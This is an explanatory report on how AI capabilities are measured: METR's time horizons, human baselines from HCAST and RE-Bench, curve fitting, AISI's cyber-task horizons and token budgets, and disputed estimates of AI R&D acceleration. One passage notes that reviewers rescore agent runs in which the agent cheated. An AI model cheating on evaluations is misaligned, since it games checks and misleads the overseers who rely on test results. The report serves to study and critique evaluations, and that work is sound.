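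These findings are compatible with the failures on open-ended research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. People may still make most of the important choices while AI lets them test them much faster.

### Objections to the index

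An index has no natural unit, unlike a measure of distance or time. If a model's index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the pace of progress has doubled only if each point represents the same amount of progress. Combining the same benchmarks differently could stretch the upper part of the scale and produce an acceleration, or compress it and remove one. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the result depends on such choices.

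A single large improvement can also look like a lasting change of speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of public models could reflect one jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but he argues that the scores of newer internal models rule this out. Those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic report, to 1.9. Internal models make the evidence more current, but outsiders can't run the benchmarks on them to check the scores.

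A new kind of model can also increase the pace of progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival doesn't explain the later doubling. But another new training technique could have a similar effect, whether people or AI came up with it.

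METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the recent growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index may also overstate progress on the messier work that Kirgis and colleagues tested, because it covers mostly tasks with clear answers.

The redactions make these objections harder to settle. METR published its main conclusions freely and disclosed what kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check the finding that there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. Full publication might not have ended the disagreement, because METR considered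 much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

The difficulty is greatest when the measured pace is close to a policy threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The confidence interval on the main index, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

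## Recruiting professionals and measuring what they can do

The significance of a model matching skilled professionals depends on who those people were and how the tester measured their performance. Many of METR's expert baselines come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 97 of them, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

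### Choosing the people

The tester first has to decide which people the claim is about. To show whether a model could raise a novice to the level of an apprentice, the tester needs scores from novices and apprentices, and a top specialist's score would be little help. To show whether a model could replace a research department, the tester needs to compare the model with a team, because colleagues divide the work and catch each other's mistakes.

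For HCAST, METR wanted people who would do this kind of work in their jobs. David Rein, HCAST's lead author, said on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that timing random people would not produce a useful figure. METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

A skilled professional can still be the wrong person for a task. METR's staff matched contractors to tasks by hand, and Rein said that a contractor might fail simply because they had never used the tool a task depended on. SecureBio reduced this problem in VCT by giving virologists questions from their own specialties. Matching can also introduce a bias. ErnestScribbler (2026) suggests in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make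 those tasks look shorter than they would be for the rest of the group, but could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

METR's contractors also had little context, the knowledge of a project that its regular staff have but a task description leaves out. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect by giving contractors real repairs to make to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Contractors often had to learn about the project's tools before they could start.

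HCAST tasks need less context than those repairs, so the gap is probably smaller. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A model that completes "two-hour tasks" may therefore save an experienced employee only a few minutes on each.

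### Giving people the agent's instructions and tools

METR's contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents and generally had the same instructions and tools. METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task, which showed that the instructions were sufficient. Kwa and colleagues left many of these trial runs out of the baseline because they were done by METR's own staff or under different conditions.

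People can take longer than AI models to absorb the same instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The time a short task takes may depend as much on how it is written as on how hard it is. For tasks of under a minute, METR used a separate web application and stopped the clock as soon as the person chose an answer.

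People may also use AI without telling the tester. METR recorded contractors' screens and audio, reviewed the recordings for cheating, and discarded HCAST attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. Without that check, a tester might compare a new model with people who had help from an older one. The new model would then look weaker than it is, which is dangerous if a developer is trying to rule out a capability.

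RE-Bench's rules allowed AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. A reasonable argument for allowing them is that many professionals now work with AI. But a human baseline measured with AI tools goes out of date as the tools improve, so testers would have to keep repeating it. A baseline measured without them stays comparable for longer, though it represents fewer and fewer real workplaces.

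### Setting pay and time limits

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reports that researchers studying how people make decisions with AI help most often pay bonuses for performance, usually measured by accuracy. One such study paid participants $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Baselines for agentic tasks require far more effort from each person, so a badly designed payment scheme can do more damage.

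METR paid HCAST contractors for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. This encouraged them to work quickly, but also to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Rein said that contractors also sometimes got bored. Some of the failures METR recorded therefore reflect the payment scheme and are only weak evidence that the person couldn't have done the task.

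RE-Bench drew on the same pool of contractors but told them to get the best score they could in eight hours. Because partial progress counts, they had less reason to abandon a hard problem. The test produces a score instead of a completion time, so METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

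### Turning successes and failures into a task length

Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of about 460 attempts at their HCAST tasks succeeded (62%). Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the same 286 successes to HCAST and RE-Bench together, out of 558 attempts, which would be 51%. On tasks that take under a minute, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%), but on the longer tasks they often succeeded less than half the time. Altogether, the baselines took 2,529 hours.

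To calculate a task's length, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

*t* = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *tₙ*)^(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of successes. METR uses this instead of an ordinary average because some people take several times as long as others, and a single slow attempt could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean was better at predicting which tasks models could do.

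Suppose five people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and two give up after 10 hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or 4 hours. This figure excludes the two who gave up, although they spent a total of 20 hours on the task, compared with 14 for the three who finished.

One way to include the two people who gave up is to treat them as if they had succeeded when they stopped. The geometric mean of all five times is then (2 × 4 × 8 × 10 × 10)^(1/5), or about 5.8 hours. This is still too low if they would have needed longer. Survival analysis, a method from medical research that Rein mentions as an option, assumes only that each of them needed more than 10 hours. The median time is then 8 hours, however long those two would have needed.

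| Treatment of the two people who gave up | Task length (hours) |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 |
| Count them as finishing at 10 hours | 5.8 |
| Take the median, with both above 10 hours | 8.0 |

METR leaves failures out because estimating how the chance of success rises with time would require many more attempts at each task, and because a substantial share of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. If the two people in the example had quit because they lacked a particular programming skill, 4 hours might be a fair estimate for people who have it.

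Other failures show that a task is hard, for instance when it requires a lucky guess. Leaving those out makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates what a model achieves by completing them. Kwa and colleagues think this bias is largest on long tasks, where most people may fail. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting failures would raise METR's time horizons by 28–47%.

The contractors' lack of context causes the opposite error, making tasks look longer than they would be for an established employee. The two biases don't reliably cancel out. The missing context probably matters more for claims about replacing experienced staff, since it made METR's own repairs take at least five times as long.

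### How many attempts a task needs

Small samples make even a well-run baseline imprecise. METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A task that someone finishes in six hours might therefore take a typical contractor between two and 18 hours.

More attempts narrow the range, but slowly. In METR's model of this variation, the natural logarithm of a person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78. With *n* successes, the true length lies within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78/√*n*) of the geometric mean about 80% of the time. For the three successes in the example, the factor is about 1.8, which puts the 80% range around the 4-hour estimate at 2.2 to 7.1 hours. Narrowing the factor to 1.5 takes about six successes. Kwa and colleagues had an average of three or four per measured task.

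Testers can also give a model more chances than they gave the people. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each run, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent runs. That would make it look better than people who succeeded 60% of the time with one attempt each, though it is only a third as reliable per attempt. METR avoids this in its time horizons by using the success rate across all of an agent's runs. Taking the best of several runs is fair when a user could do the same, but then the people should get several attempts too, as they did in METR's longer RE-Bench comparisons.

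### Publishing enough to check the comparison

Readers can spot these problems only if the tester describes the baseline. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should describe who the baseline participants were, how they were recruited and how the tester drew out their best performance. They should also report the participants' scores and explain any differences between the participants' test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

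Developers may describe a model as scoring "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were, a common fault that McCaslin and colleagues note, citing a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. That description could fit a model that beats the average undergraduate or one that beats the average virologist.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

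Their comparison also shows the risk of borrowing a baseline. Reed and colleagues note that the human score for VCT came from its multiple-response format, whereas Gemini took an easier multiple-choice version. The chart therefore overstates Gemini's lead on that test. Google DeepMind could have avoided this by testing people on the multiple-choice version or giving Gemini the multiple-response one.

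Publishing data also lets outsiders test a baseline's assumptions, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's. None of the three developers in Reed and colleagues' study stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions about the model. If a developer chooses the human comparison group after seeing the model's score, it can pick whichever group supports the conclusion it wants, so it would be better to name the group beforehand.

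### The longest tasks

Human baselines are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for testing the strongest models. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than in the smaller suite, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

Even the times for those five tasks may not be measured completion times. The suite contained five RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at eight hours because that was the time limit. The earlier suite had six measured long tasks, and Kwa and colleagues also refer to six RE-Bench tasks rated at eight hours. These matching numbers suggest that the measured long tasks are the RE-Bench ones. If so, METR had no record of how long anyone took to finish a task of more than eight hours under baseline conditions.

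Rein said long tasks are difficult to baseline because they require people with more specialised expertise, who cost more, are harder to find, and still fail more often. He estimated that HCAST's baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but was unsure of the figure.

As a rough calculation, suppose a tester wants three successes on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, and half of all attempts fail after the same amount of work. That would take 30 × 6 × 40 = 7,200 hours, nearly three times as many as Kwa and colleagues needed for their whole suite, and cost $720,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A large developer could pay that, since Active Site's laboratory trial cost more than twice as much, but a non-profit would find it harder. Neither could easily find 180 specialists who are free for a week.

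### What testers use instead

When METR has no successful attempt to work from, a researcher usually estimates how long the task would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate is based on earlier trial runs or on similar tasks that people have completed. According to METR's March 2026 analysis, 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Estimating is only slightly less accurate than timing one person, and it costs much less.

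METR could check its time estimates only on tasks that someone had also completed under timed conditions. Nobody has completed most of the long tasks that way, so their estimates could be less accurate. METR also thinks its estimates for most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because when researchers misjudge many tasks at random, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be ones they overestimated.

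Estimators can also have a different person in mind. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, annotators judged how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took considerably longer on the easiest repairs than the annotators estimated. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. This costs almost nothing, but a tester would still need some measured human times to check the estimates.

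Competitions supply real solving times for free, such as the fastest-team times in Cybench. If solving times vary as much as METR's contractors' did, the fastest of 100 equally skilled entrants would typically finish in about a seventh of the median time, and the fastest of 20 in closer to a quarter. Two equally hard puzzles could therefore have very different record times just because one competition had more entrants.

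A task's price is another possible measure. Kwa and colleagues mention SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. A price reflects both how long the work takes and how scarce the necessary skill is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that completion time doesn't reflect scarcity. Multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation.

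Rein doubted that prices would predict models' success better, because models are already strong in areas where people need years of training. He compared this to the 1940s, when paying people to multiply ten-digit numbers was expensive but machines were about to make it trivial. He is probably right about prediction, but the scarcity of expertise matters a great deal for judging danger. A model that supplies expertise few attackers have may add more risk than one that saves them several hours of routine work, even if both tasks take a specialist the same time.

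Testers can also skip timing and ask experts to judge the results. In its November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This method works for tasks with no clear finishing point. However, the judges set the standard, and testers can't know how often a person would meet it unless the judges also score human-written entries.

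### What "beats experts" can mean

If nobody has timed experts on week-long tasks, a claim that a model beats them at such work needs other evidence. Evaluators can give people and agents the same fixed time and compare their scores, as RE-Bench does, but the result applies only to that length of time. Experts overtook the best early agents on RE-Bench when both had more hours, so an agent's lead over eight hours might disappear over a week.

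Another option is to compare the success rates of agents and people on the same tasks. METR's time horizons instead compare an agent's success rate with a fixed target, usually 50%. But people also fail: in the worked example, only three of the five succeeded, so an agent that completed the task in 60% of its runs would be about as reliable as the group.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their contractors the same way they did for models. It came to only about an hour and a half, although METR would have paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper, so on that comparison a model had already passed skilled professionals in early 2025.

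METR gives the contractors' figure little weight because so many of them had a financial reason to stop early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with this figure, though imperfect, is still likely to reflect progress towards human-level performance better than using a fixed success rate. The argument has some merit, because even motivated experts fail at long tasks, and a fixed target of 50% or 80% may be higher than their own success rate. But if the contractors would have succeeded much more often with better incentives, the comparison would greatly exaggerate how well models perform relative to them. Paying a new group to persist on a few of the long tasks would be a cheap way to find out.

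The weakest evidence that a model can do a week's work is its success on tasks whose long human completion times were only estimated. If an estimate can be off by a factor of four in either direction, a task estimated at 20 hours could take a person anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. A single success on such a task can't establish that the model can do a week's work, and a developer can't cite the 20-hour estimate to argue that it can't. Using many tasks helps if the errors are independent, but not if the estimators tend to err in the same direction.

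## Turning success rates into a task length

METR combines the time people take on its tasks with agents' pass rates to give each model a time horizon, expressed as a task length. A pass rate depends on the mix of tasks, so a model that passes 60% of one suite might pass only 30% of another with more long tasks. A task length is easier to compare, as long as tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

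### Fitting the curve

METR runs each agent several times on every task. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now starts six. Reviewers check whether the agent had enough tokens and rescore runs in which it cheated. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, even on tasks that produce a graded score.

The next step is to fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's human time. With logarithms to base 2, METR's formula is

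*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the probability that the agent passes the task, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

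Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of passing it is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to 23%.

The curve also gives the length at which the agent would succeed at any other rate:

*tₚ* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*).

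For an 80% success rate, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, and ln 4 divided by 0.6 is about 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2.3 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

### What the number means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, though people often take them to mean how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for AISI's Zero Energy range, but that figure is a running time, not a horizon.

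METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can pass some of them every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help mainly with the mixed third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task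 had the same result, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent.

### Estimates from March 2025 to May 2026

| Date | Tasks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about 50 minutes | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days since 2023 |
| March 2026 | 228, with a corrected fit | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | – |
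| May 2026 | 228 | Values above 16 hours unreliable | – |
| November 2026 | New suite with harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

METR's first results, in March 2025, covered models going back to GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date to find the doubling time. In a later version of the paper, they estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240).

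The January 2026 revision hardly changed the trend since 2019, but it shortened the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Part of this apparent speed-up came from changing the test. METR explained that estimates had fallen for older models and risen for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, for example, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

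In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspected that the drop just showed how much a few tasks could affect the estimate.

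On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and noted that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The November 2026 report

In METR's report of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used a new suite with much longer tasks. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

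The 27-hour figure doesn't continue the earlier series smoothly. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have passed 27 hours in June. Either the old suite overstated Opus 4.6's horizon, or tasks of a given length are harder in the new suite. A doubling time is therefore more reliable when all the models in the trend took the same tasks.

Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon because a horizon is not a maximum. With the slope from the worked example, a model with that horizon would pass about 42% of 40-hour tasks. But Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the length of the tasks is much less certain than the model's ability to finish them.

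The report also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Another task was to design AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the entries useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. An entry could presumably meet the bar without being useful.

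These results don't have their own time horizon or doubling time. METR had few such tasks, and Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The progress on evaluation design shows that models are improving at some of this work, but not whether their judgement is improving as fast as their coding. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has driven much of the progress in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

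### Horizons for hacking tasks

AISI applies the same idea to its self-contained hacking tasks, usually at an 80% success rate. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Experts had completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI used experts' time estimates for the rest.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

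The estimate depends on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The agreement supports the claim of rapid growth in both fields, but the two results are not independent because many of the same models appear in both trends.

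AISI's horizons apply only under a fixed token budget. Without that limit, AISI can't calculate a horizon for the best models, because their success curve never falls to 80% within the suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. With a slope of 0.6, making a task ten times as long divides the odds of success by about seven, whether the length rises from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

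Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then fitted a flexible curve, shared by all models, relating difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes may therefore have improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the best of METR's own versions did.

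METR had already agreed in January 2026 that a flexible curve would be better in principle, but said that it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters and wanted a method people could easily understand (METR, 2026). The flexible curves it tried that March predicted unseen results less well than a simple curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate flexible curve to each model instead of sharing one across models.

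The reanalysis is convincing about the flat stretch, but its largest corrections are to models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the plot almost exactly matched METR's graph. METR's graph therefore seems to track a real ability, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

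Their method also doesn't show how difficulty changes with length beyond the tasks they studied, which take up to 30 hours. Difficulty might rise more steeply among longer tasks, or it might level off again, in which case horizons could increase sharply without much improvement in the models.

### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from one person or is an estimate. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

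Trends are more robust than individual horizons because many errors cancel out. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the time between doublings would stay the same. METR made a similar argument in January, saying that the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any model's exact horizon.

That defence doesn't apply to errors that grow with task length. If METR's time estimates for its longest tasks are too high, as it suspects, then it has overestimated recent models' horizons more than older models', and progress appears to have accelerated more than it has. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore stronger evidence for the long-run trend than for a recent change in speed.

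METR has also tried to correct for random errors in the human times. It added more noise, measured how much the horizons changed, and worked backwards to estimate what they would be with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this suggested lowering the 50% horizon by about 25–40%, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to roughly 7 to 9 hours. ErnestScribbler's correction, which counts failed human attempts, would raise the same horizon to 15 to 18 hours. METR cautions that its noise correction is very uncertain, so neither range is a better estimate of Opus 4.6's ability. The gap between the two ranges is a reason for developers to put little weight on a difference of a few hours.

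### The shortage of long tasks

A horizon is most reliable when the suite has many tasks on both sides of it. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and its position depends on the slope. Suppose a model passes 70% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its horizon would be about 43 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 31 hours with a slope of 0.9.

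Results on very easy tasks can then affect the estimate in unexpected ways. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and removing them made it steeper.

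Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data are also too limited to support long-range forecasts. Four reasonable models of progress fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also disputes METR's 80% horizons, though he accepts the main conclusion of METR's analysis.

METR concedes much of this. It says its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom separately. When METR tried alternative curves, recent models' 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%. It also warned that forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how growth might speed up. In one forecasting model it cites, changing only that assumption moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

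METR responded by building longer tasks, which let it report horizons above 16 hours again. But the new suite relies on estimated times, so it has done less to fix the shortage of human measurements than the shortage of tasks. The shortage of human measurements also affects the proposal to halt development when METR's horizon reaches two months. At 167 working hours a month, reaching that threshold from a 27-hour horizon would take 3.6 more doublings, or about 13 months at the latest rate and 25 months at the original one. Checking whether a model had reached it would require tasks far longer than any with reliable human times.

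### Tidy tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* challenges the common inference from the graph that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work, and end in something a program can check, whereas many jobs involve vague goals and other people.

Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This supports applying the trend beyond the tidiest tasks, though a program could score even METR's messier tasks. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

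Horizons also vary by subject. METR found horizons for maths similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to maths puzzles, treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark that depends on the human baseline and the kind of task, rather than as a fixed property of a model. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore not a substitute for one measured in laboratory biology, or even in hacking.

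METR also says that tidy tasks may overstate models' abilities. Developers can train a model on anything a program can grade, so the tasks that are easiest to score tend to resemble those models have been trained on. The judgement tasks in the November report were partly meant to address this. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

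Tidy tasks are still useful for ruling out a dangerous capability, because failing an easy test is more informative than passing one.

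## Budgets, repeated runs and error bars

An agent's failure on an easy task is informative only if the agent had a fair chance to pass. A fair chance requires a large enough budget and several attempts, which make agentic tests slow and expensive.

### What an agentic test costs

METR runs each model six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these would finish in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks per model because its software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs flagged as possible cheating. Before the runs start, staff have to get the model working in a scaffold and tune the setup on a separate, smaller set of tasks.

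Usage fees for a single run are often modest. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on a data-analysis benchmark to more than $450 on a web-browsing one. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing test because including it would have cost an estimated $20,000. On the same test, running GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two percentage points apart.

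Long hacking tasks cost more per run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 a run.

Human labor costs more than that. METR has to pay for human baselines and build its tasks, and Rein said on AXRP that building the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part. Testers can spread those costs over many models, but they have to review each model's runs separately.

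### How the budget changes the answer

A token budget limits how much text a model can process and produce in one attempt, including its reasoning. The AI Security Institute has set budgets of 2.5 million tokens for its easier CTFs, 50 million for practitioner and expert CTFs, and 100 million for cyber ranges. It also plots progress against tokens used, so a reader can see how many attempts had succeeded by any point up to the limit.

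On hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that pace, another 25 points would take a further 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

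AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers a model's measured time horizon. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon for hacking from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, but extrapolation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

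AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for its main trend so that old and new models remain comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but results obtained under it are a poor basis for ruling out a capability, since an attacker can use more tokens.

Outside cybersecurity, larger budgets have had mixed effects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares each benchmark's usual budget with a larger one:

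| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
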